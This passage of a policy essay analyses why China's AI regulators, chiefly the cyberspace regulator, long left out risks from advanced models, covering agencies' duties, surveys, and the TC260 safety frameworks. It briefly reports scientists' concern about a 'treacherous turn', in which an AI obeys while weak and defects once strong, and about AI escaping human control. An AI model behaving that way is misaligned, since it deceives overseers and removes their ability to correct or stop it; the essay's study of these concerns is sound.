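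The idea did reach the science ministry. Zeng also sat on the ministry's expert committee for AI governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. The committee's national principles of June 2019 contain a similar call for research, but they use the phrase "more advanced AI" rather than the terms AGI or superintelligence.

The principles seem to have had little effect on how the academy talked about its own models. They call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", but in an official video from 2021, one of the academy's experts compared the development of large models to "an arms race in AI" and said the academy had a duty to release them "under China's discourse leadership".

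### Scientists on superhuman AI

Huang Tiejun, the academy head who presented WuDao 2.0 with Zhang Hongjiang, had argued in a 2015 article that machines could match or surpass the human brain and repeatedly improve themselves. He was hopeful about the result, but wrote that it remained to be seen "whether we'll encounter angels or devils", as translated in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*.

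In 2021, the year of WuDao 2.0, Huang, the computer scientist Gao Wen and five others expressed much greater concern in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They traced the danger to three sources: people cannot explain how the models work, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a conscious machine might escape control. They also discussed a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys while it is weak and stops obeying once it is strong. Good behaviour in early tests would then be weak evidence of how a system would behave later. They thought that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly designs better AI, would by default end in catastrophe.

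Their remedies were weaker than their diagnosis. They recommended research on interpretability, explicit limits on what an AI may do, technical standards, and monitoring that could interrupt a system. They also suggested giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the best ones, but said it would be extremely difficult to reproduce how people acquired their values. They did not propose licences, mandatory tests for models, or an agency to run the tests. They complained that Chinese researchers and companies cared more about developing AI than about the safety of AGI.

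Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, was more concerned about existing systems. In a speech at the 2022 Wuzhen internet conference, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines' intelligence was still "so rudimentary". He meant mainly that neural networks are unreliable and hard to steer. He considered deepfake fraud a serious danger and dismissed the risk of people misusing AI to create weapons. Zhang was chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he had a commercial reason to stress such problems.

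According to Concordia Consulting's *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), few leading Chinese experts worried about advanced AI before 2023. GPT-3 led more academics to discuss the issue, but the country's two main AI conferences, one of them run by BAAI, still held no session dedicated to it.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey with 1,032 valid responses, collected between May and July 2021, around the time WuDao 2.0 was released. About 68% of respondents thought that strong AI, meaning AI at or above human level, posed a risk to human existence, but 77% thought people should develop it. The most commonly chosen date for its arrival was 2050. Among respondents with academic honours, 72% saw an existential risk, but only about 5% expected AI to reach human level by 2030.

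These figures are weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general, because the researchers distributed the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts and nearly a third of the respondents worked in AI. The question was also yes-or-no, so the answers don't distinguish people who thought disaster was likely from those who thought it was only possible. Still, many technically minded people were apparently willing to call strong AI an existential risk when asked, although few of them raised the subject in public.

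### Diplomats and standards writers

China's Foreign Ministry published two position papers on AI before ChatGPT. The first, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021), raised the long-term risks of military AI for strategic security and ethics. China submitted the second, on AI ethics, to a United Nations arms-control meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2022. Xinhua (2022) reported that Li Song, the disarmament ambassador, repeated there that AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable". According to AGORA's summary, the paper also emphasised human control in research and development.

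The diplomats were addressing other governments, and their ministry did not regulate Chinese laboratories. A week later, Zeng Yi praised the second paper in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022), an article for an English-language state newspaper also aimed mainly at readers abroad.

The national standards committee for information security, which was closer to the cyberspace regulator, raised concerns in a 2019 white paper that algorithms could develop unexpected properties and that autonomous ones might improve themselves. The tests for generative AI that the committee later published do not mention self-improvement.

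| Text | Official body it reached | Did that body write binding AI rules before 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Science ministry, through Zeng Yi's committee seat and its sponsorship of BAAI | No; it wrote guidance |
| Standards committee's white paper, 2019 | The committee itself, which worked with the cyberspace regulator | No, but the regulator did |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Chinese Academy of Engineering, which paid for the study as an advisory project | No; it advised the government |
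| Zeng and Sun's survey, 2021 | None known; they published it in March 2023 | – |
| Foreign Ministry papers, 2021 and 2022 | Foreign Ministry | No |

The table shows only the routes that left a public trace. Scientists may also have spoken to regulators in private.

### What other governments required in 2022

In 2022, no major government reviewed large language models before they were trained or released. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that October, but it was guidance and dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. An executive order of October 2023 first required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government.

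The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by use, much as CAICT's tests did, and set no special duties for general-purpose models. In December 2022 the member states agreed to add some, but only as a negotiating position. The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. The British government wanted existing regulators to handle AI within their own sectors. General laws, such as those on data protection, applied in all these places, as they did in China.

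China was therefore not unusually lax. Its deep synthesis rule of November 2022 was even binding on machine-written text, although it dealt with content and labels.

### Duty, weakness or lack of persuasion

No official had a duty to examine WuDao 2.0, but that doesn't fully explain why none chose to. The science ministry could have funded an examination, and its own experts had called for research into the risks of more advanced AI. But the ministry was also responsible for promoting frontier technology, which may have discouraged scrutiny. A model that appeared to beat Google's was a success for the ministry, and looking for dangers in it would have brought little reward.

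The weakness of the models is a stronger explanation for 2021. WuDao 2.0 could write a passable poem, and its developers never properly documented the largest version. Even people who took superhuman AI seriously mostly thought it was decades away. Specialists in AI governance were not thinking much about language models either. In October 2022 Zhang Hui, Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng, who worked at a state-backed AI laboratory, Tsinghua and a provincial science department, submitted an article ranking AI risks by urgency. They put medical AI first, followed by facial recognition, self-driving cars and smart homes, and did not mention large language models.

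It is harder to tell whether anyone had tried to persuade the leadership and failed. The subject was not off limits, since in November 2021 a Politburo meeting under Xi listed AI *anquan* (here probably security) alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and data security as areas the state had to govern better. But the scientists who worried most had not yet convinced their own field to hold a conference session on the subject, and they had no draft that a regulator could approve. Detailed proposals came later, including a model AI law that a group of experts drafted in 2023. Under it, developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses, would need a yearly report from a mostly external body, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*.

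The record from 2021 and 2022 makes it hard to tell whether the models were too weak to worry officials or warnings about losing control of AI had failed to persuade them, since officials who thought the models harmless had no reason to listen. The two explanations are easier to separate in July 2023, after the release of GPT-4. That month China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He spoke eight days after the agencies signed the measures on generative AI, which contain no such requirement. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements on AI governance by MIRI, an American group that warns of extinction from AI, quotes no official Chinese warning about loss of control from before 2023.

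## How far the division of duties explains China's regulatory priorities

The cyberspace regulator led work on every binding national rule on AI up to July 2023, and none of those rules dealt with the dangers of highly capable models. Officials and experts mentioned such dangers in a few unenforceable documents.

| Case | Lead agency | Trigger | Main harms named | Legal force | Advanced-AI risk |
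|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Science ministry, probably | AlphaGo; a proposal from scientists | Job losses, privacy, threats to stability | Guidance | Research on "robot alienation" |
| Ethics principles and norms, 2019 and 2021 | Expert committee under the science ministry | Follow-up to the 2017 plan | Bias, leaks of private data | Guidance | Research on more advanced AI; human control |
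| Trustworthy AI tests, 2021 | CAICT, under the industry ministry | International principles; the cyberspace regulator's request for help | Unreliable or insecure products | Voluntary | Caution advised in a white paper, but no test |
| Recommendation rule, 2021 | Cyberspace regulator | Toutiao; delivery riders | Loss of control over news, addiction, unfair treatment | Binding | None |
| Algorithm registry, 2022 | Cyberspace regulator | The recommendation rule | Influence on public opinion | Binding | None; unreleased models exempt |
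| Deep synthesis rule, 2022 | Cyberspace regulator | Face-swap scandals | Fake news, misuse of faces and voices | Binding | None |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Cyberspace regulator, with six others | ChatGPT | Forbidden or false content, bias | Binding | None |
| Large language models, 2020–2022 | No agency | – | None by regulators | None | Left to developers and scientists |

In the table, the lead agency and the legal force change together, so it is hard to tell whether the division of duties or the legal force mattered. An expert committee can recommend research on a distant danger without requiring anyone to act. Someone drafting a binding rule has to specify what companies must do and how officials could check, and in 2021 hardly anyone could have done that for loss of control.

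Two documents from September 2021 help to separate the effect of the issuing agency from the effect of legal force, because neither carried penalties. The cyberspace regulator's guiding opinions on algorithms did not mention advanced AI. Eight days later, the science ministry's expert committee published norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. This difference favours the division of duties as an explanation, but it comes from a single pair of documents, and the regulator was writing about online algorithms while the committee was writing about AI in general.

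### The causal claim in steps

For the division of duties to explain the pattern, three things have to be true:

1. An agency's duties decide which problems it hears about and treats as its own.
2. The agency that can write binding rules gets its problems onto the leadership's agenda.
3. That agency's tools carry the same focus into later rules.

There is good evidence, with exceptions, that each agency treated AI roughly as it already treated everything else. In January 2022 Sheehan described three approaches to governing AI. The cyberspace regulator was writing rules for online algorithms, with public opinion as its main concern. CAICT was building tools to test and certify "trustworthy" systems, and the science ministry was publishing ethical principles and encouraging review committees. Sheehan thought the regulator's approach was the most mature and had the strongest political backing.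 The regulator's clause on delivery riders fits the pattern less well because labour was outside its field, though its monitoring of online anger may explain the clause.

The second step rests on weaker evidence. In a 2023 paper, Sheehan concluded that the regulator put its "pet issues" before the Party's Central Committee, wrote the drafts after the committee had approved those issues, and brought in other ministries as co-signatories near the end. But the same order of events would fit just as well if the regulator had been following instructions from the Party commission that Xi then chaired.

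The third step has the clearest documentary evidence. The regulator reused its 2018 test, whether a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, in its rules of 2021, 2022 and 2023. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding, because officials can attach it to each new rule without designing a new disclosure system. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

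The cyberspace regulator decided which chatbots to examine by using a test it had devised for forums and microblogs. Reusing a test this way can preserve a gap without anyone choosing it, and officials never had to decide afresh whether to leave out models that stayed in the laboratory.

### Rival explanations

Three other explanations cover much of the same ground.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that fit badly |
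|---|---|---|---|
| Division of duties | Each agency names harms from its own field, and new agencies bring new harms | Product tests, recommendation rule, registry | Generative AI measures, which the science ministry signed without adding advanced AI |
| Leaders' concern for information control | Stability appears in every agency's documents, and duties change when leaders' priorities do | 2017 plan, content clauses in all the binding rules | Tests of face scanners; protection for delivery riders |
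| Growth first | Officials drop the requirements that would cost industry most | 2017 plan, softening of the generative AI draft | Content checks, which are expensive but stayed |
| Immature technology | Governments ignore advanced AI until models improve | 2017 plan, recommendation rule, WuDao 2.0 | Generative AI measures, which followed GPT-4 |

The leaders' concern for information control is the hardest to separate from the division of duties, because it came before that division. If leaders gave the cyberspace regulator its remit in 2014 because they feared losing control of information, that fear shaped regulatory priorities through the remit, and the remit itself was perhaps not much of a cause. Sheehan considers information control, and the political stability that depends on it, the overriding goal of the AI rules. He ranks AI's effects on ordinary people second and China's ambition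 to lead in the technology third.

But leaders do not seem to have dictated the details of the AI rules. Sheehan found no state media reports of Xi directing them, though such reports often appear when Xi takes charge of a policy. The rules were also less uncompromising than Sheehan expects of Xi's interventions, and he could trace many provisions to academics and think tanks. The leadership's fears explain well why content was a priority and why the agency that handled it was powerful. They explain less well why the regulator chose filing forms and labels, or why it applied the same test of public influence to one technology after another.

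The government's concern for growth explains what the rules left out better than what they contained. It accounts for the exemption for research and the weaker duties on accuracy in 2023. But a government that cared only about growth would also have relaxed the checks on political content, which delayed chatbot releases and gave companies a good deal of work.

The immaturity of the technology has the same limitation. It explains why Chinese officials, like most governments, were silent about advanced AI in 2017 and 2021, but not why China's first binding AI rules concerned news feeds and fake videos. Recommendation algorithms, at least, were a mature technology with millions of users, so regulators may have been dealing with the AI that people were using. An agency with different duties might have started there too, but worried more about prices and less about "positive energy".

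### What two Chinese studies add

Liu and Yang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, tried to measure what Chinese AI policy covers. They searched the websites of the Central Committee, the State Council, the cyberspace regulator, both ministries and other bodies for documents from January 2017 to April 2024. Their keywords included "data", "network", "information" and "computing power" as well as "artificial intelligence". They kept 42 texts and coded each by hand, in two rounds, for the subjects, participants and types of policy it covered. A text could count under more than one subject.

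| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Subjects (64 codes) | Data protection 35; algorithms 15; general governance 12; computing power 2 |
| Participants (115 codes) | Managers 37; developers 34; suppliers 34; users 10 |
| Types of policy (42 texts) | Laws and regulations 22; plans 9; standards 6; principles 5 |
| Texts per year, 2017 to April 2024 | 2, 0, 1, 2, 10, 13, 12, 2 |

The count gives some support to the division of duties as an explanation, because binding law was concentrated in the cyberspace regulator's field. The algorithms category consists of recommendation, pop-up messages, comment threads, deep synthesis and account management, which all belong to that field. Laws and regulations made up 60% of the codes in the category. In general governance, which includes the ethics principles and development plans, plans were the largest group, at a third.

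The figures are less useful on social stability. More than half of the subject codes concern data protection, but the search terms included "data" and "network", which would turn up a lot of data law. The share is therefore weak evidence that officials worried about privacy more than public opinion. Liu and Yang also did not code texts by issuing agency, so their count can't show whether different agencies noticed different harms. They had no category for severe risks from advanced models either. Their introduction mentions technology getting out of control, but the examples that follow are privacy leaks, misuse of data, discrimination, information cocoons and lost jobs.

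*基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* (Sheng, Liu and Yao, 2026) examines how the cyber police, the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry share responsibility for what generative AI produces. All three authors work at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their study makes the division of duties look much less tidy than it does on paper, where the police deal with crime, the regulator with content, and the industry ministry with technical standards and companies' compliance.

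In practice, several agencies can be responsible for the same case. A fabricated news story may need both the cyberspace regulator and the police, and a company's use of data must meet both the industry ministry's technical standards and the regulator's content rules. Sheng and colleagues say this can lead agencies to duplicate enforcement or to leave the case to one another, which they compare to the old image of many dragons governing the same water. They propose a coordination office under the Party's cyberspace office, a shared database, and joint responses that start automatically once false information has spread beyond a set level. It is mildly surprising that police researchers want the cyberspace regulator in charge, and this makes their proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to expand police powers.

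The blurred boundaries between the agencies are a problem for any account in which each considers only the harms within its own remit. The three agencies' duties overlapped on content, but none overlapped with any other body's on loss of control. The study's highest level of risk covers incitement to violence, terrorism, large-scale false information and faked videos of national leaders. The study is about content, so this is weak evidence of its authors' views on other dangers. It also relies on the rules and general descriptions of enforcement, without a sample of cases.

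### How leaders changed the duties after 2023

In 2023 the leadership gave the science ministry a position much like the cyberspace regulator's by reviving the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, and making the ministry its office. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, became the commission's chair. The ministry gave up peripheral work such as agricultural technology and concentrated on strategy, reform of the research system, and technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers. According to Sheehan, people there now compare it to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, although the ministry has a more direct role in allocating money.

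The science ministry thus moved closer to the leadership, but it has been less involved in domestic AI regulation since 2023. The industry ministry took over AI ethics reviews, with draft measures in 2025 and final measures in 2026.

Official interest in advanced AI grew as the science ministry withdrew, which suggests that the ministry's duties were not the main reason for that interest. Part of the explanation may be that particular people held the concern and could take it elsewhere. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee behind the ministry's 2021 norms. Xue and Zeng Yi, another committee member, later helped create China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes.

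The planning commission's new role is harder to document. Before 2023 its work on AI mostly concerned data centres and computing power. Sheehan reports that ChatGPT alarmed the leadership by showing how far China was behind the United States. After the campaign against technology companies, leaders reconsidered how much to control or encourage the industry. They apparently asked the commission to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

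China's leadership never announced that the National Development and Reform Commission would coordinate AI policy. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group from across the government, but he could not confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works. The public sign of this role is that the commission has been listed second among the signatories of key AI rules since mid-2023. That year the leadership also created a National Data Administration under the commission to put data to economic use. The new administration took over some of the cyberspace regulator's work on data, and its first director came from the regulator, perhaps as a compromise.

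These changes count against treating the division of duties as a fixed cause. When leaders decided that China was falling behind, they rearranged the duties within months and gave more power to an agency mainly concerned with the economy, as explanations based on growth and on leaders' priorities would predict. But the cyberspace regulator kept the compulsory tests of political content, which suggests that leaders added a priority without giving up the old one.

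### Sheehan's forecasts of January 2022

Sheehan used the agencies' duties and political weight to make several forecasts before most of this had happened, so the forecasts are a fair test of how much can be predicted from those two factors.

| Forecast | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cyberspace regulator has the upper hand | It led the rules of 2022 and 2023 and the compulsory testing of models | Right |
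| It will need CAICT's testing tools and companies' ethics committees | The industry ministry's institutes supply technical help, but the regulator's own standards committee published the main tests | Partly right |
| AI in cars and medicine may let the industry ministry take the lead | It took the lead on AI ethics reviews, starting with the 2025 draft | Right about the ministry, but by another route |
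| The science ministry's reliance on self-supervision may limit its influence | Its principles stayed voluntary, while its review system became compulsory and passed to another ministry | Mostly right |

He also suggested watching whether the industry ministry's leaders would adopt CAICT's ideas as official policy. They have done so only in part. The ministry and other agencies issued a guide to AI standards with a section on safety governance, but its drafters describe their goal, in CSET's translation, as "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry". CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) builds on the 2021 white paper and proposes a framework for companies to put safety into practice.

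Sheehan did not foresee the planning commission's rise, which followed ChatGPT and would have been hard to predict. In July 2023 he thought the science ministry might regain influence as regulators turned to the underlying technology, but so far it has not done so in domestic rules. On the whole, duties and political weight were a good guide to who would write the rules. The forecasts did not cover frontier-model risk, so their success does not explain why the rules left it out.

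### The contest over a safety institute

In 2024 China's agencies had to decide which of them would be responsible for AI safety, which was in none of their remits. The United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes for that November, and foreign experts told their Chinese contacts that China would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the body China eventually created as a way to take part in that network.

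Some Chinese experts who were already worried about AI safety used the opportunity to press the government to create an institute. According to Sheehan, parts of the bureaucracy then competed for control of it through the summer and autumn. Singer and colleagues describe rival bids from organisations in Beijing and Shanghai, some of which set up websites that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced one network in June and presented another, with a slightly different name, at the United Nations in September.

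The government avoided choosing one institution over the others. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, a group of existing institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the industry ministry's CAICT, and another of the ministry's institutes, which had done little on AI. In their 2025 paper, Singer and colleagues could not identify the agency behind the association but suspected the planning commission, and Sheehan has since been told the same.

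The association represents China abroad and has few visible functions at home. When Singer and colleagues examined it, it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name and after it in the Chinese one.

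Some members test models for severe risks, such as whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Voluntary commitments by Chinese companies also carry the association's name. AI Frontiers reports that a second round in July 2025 emphasized frontier risks slightly more, but that DeepSeek, which had signed the first round, was not among the signatories.

The contest partly fits the claim about duties, since no agency had the job and officials therefore had to argue over who owned the subject. But it also counts against the claim, because agencies were keen to take on a subject outside their remits once it offered status and a place in international meetings. They could take an interest without a formal duty, and before 2023 they may have lacked a reason to. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly to take part in the international discussion,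 and that economic growth remained its priority at home.

### Loss of control under the cyberspace regulator

TC260 and CNCERT, two bodies under the cyberspace regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. TC260 is the standards committee that wrote the tests for generative AI, and CNCERT is the national centre for responding to computer emergencies. The drafters translate *anquan* in the title as "safety", though many of the risks they list concern security. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the new version keeps the structure of the first, from September 2024, but classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them.

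The framework is guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including two that had been missing from the regulator's binding rules:

- **Weapons.** Extremists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles. The drafters recommend keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data.
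- **Loss of human control.** People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build in "circuit breakers" and a one-click way to stop a system in extreme situations.

The drafters also warn that criminals could adapt open models for malicious purposes, and that a flaw in one open model could spread to everything built on it. For the second problem, they do little more than call for better assessment. They grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. Unlike the registry's test of public influence, this grading takes some account of what a model can do. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading into a formal standard.

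Bodies under the cyberspace regulator's direction published a framework that discusses loss of control at length, so the regulator's responsibility for online content did not keep it from seeing this as a problem. That rules out a strong version of the claim that duties explain priorities. The guiding opinions of September 2021 also came from the regulator's side of government and were also guidance, but they left out advanced AI, which the framework featured prominently four years later. Since the lead agency and the legal force were much the same, something else must have changed.

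There are several possible explanations. Models had improved greatly, foreign governments had begun to discuss catastrophic risks, and China's leaders had raised AI safety themselves. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it meant, and TC260 published its first framework two months later. In April 2025 a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. The second framework followed in September. This timing is consistent with regulators responding to China's leaders, but both could also have been reacting to the same models.

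Still, the regulator had already extended its power over content from recommendations to generated text, and it could now present loss of control as another kind of *anquan*. China Daily (2025) cites a commentary on the regulator's website by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who says the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Grouping these three aims let the regulator claim a new field while keeping its old one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence through TC260's technical expertise.

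The regulator's remit was easily extended to cover the subject, so it does little to explain why the regulator ignored the subject earlier. Its duties better explain how it dealt with each risk. Companies must pass tests of political content before releasing a chatbot to the public, but the advice on weapons and loss of control is voluntary. Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain the priority.

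Sheehan wrote in 2026 that the regulator and its subordinate bodies had also begun to address psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, and that a new working group in TC260 was using the framework to plan technical standards. TC260 released a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is showing signs of recursively improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. The new version also adds a framework for managing the risks of agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same day that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic were warning about.

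But the drafters also call innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), so the pursuit of growth could explain the lack of binding rules on advanced AI just as well as the regulator's duties can. Requiring companies that already test their models for dangerous capabilities to report the results would add little work for the industry, so whether the regulator does this would help show which explanation is better. If it kept adding compulsory content checks but never asked for those results, its old duties would be the better explanation. If it asked for the results but avoided anything that delayed a release, the pursuit of growth would be.
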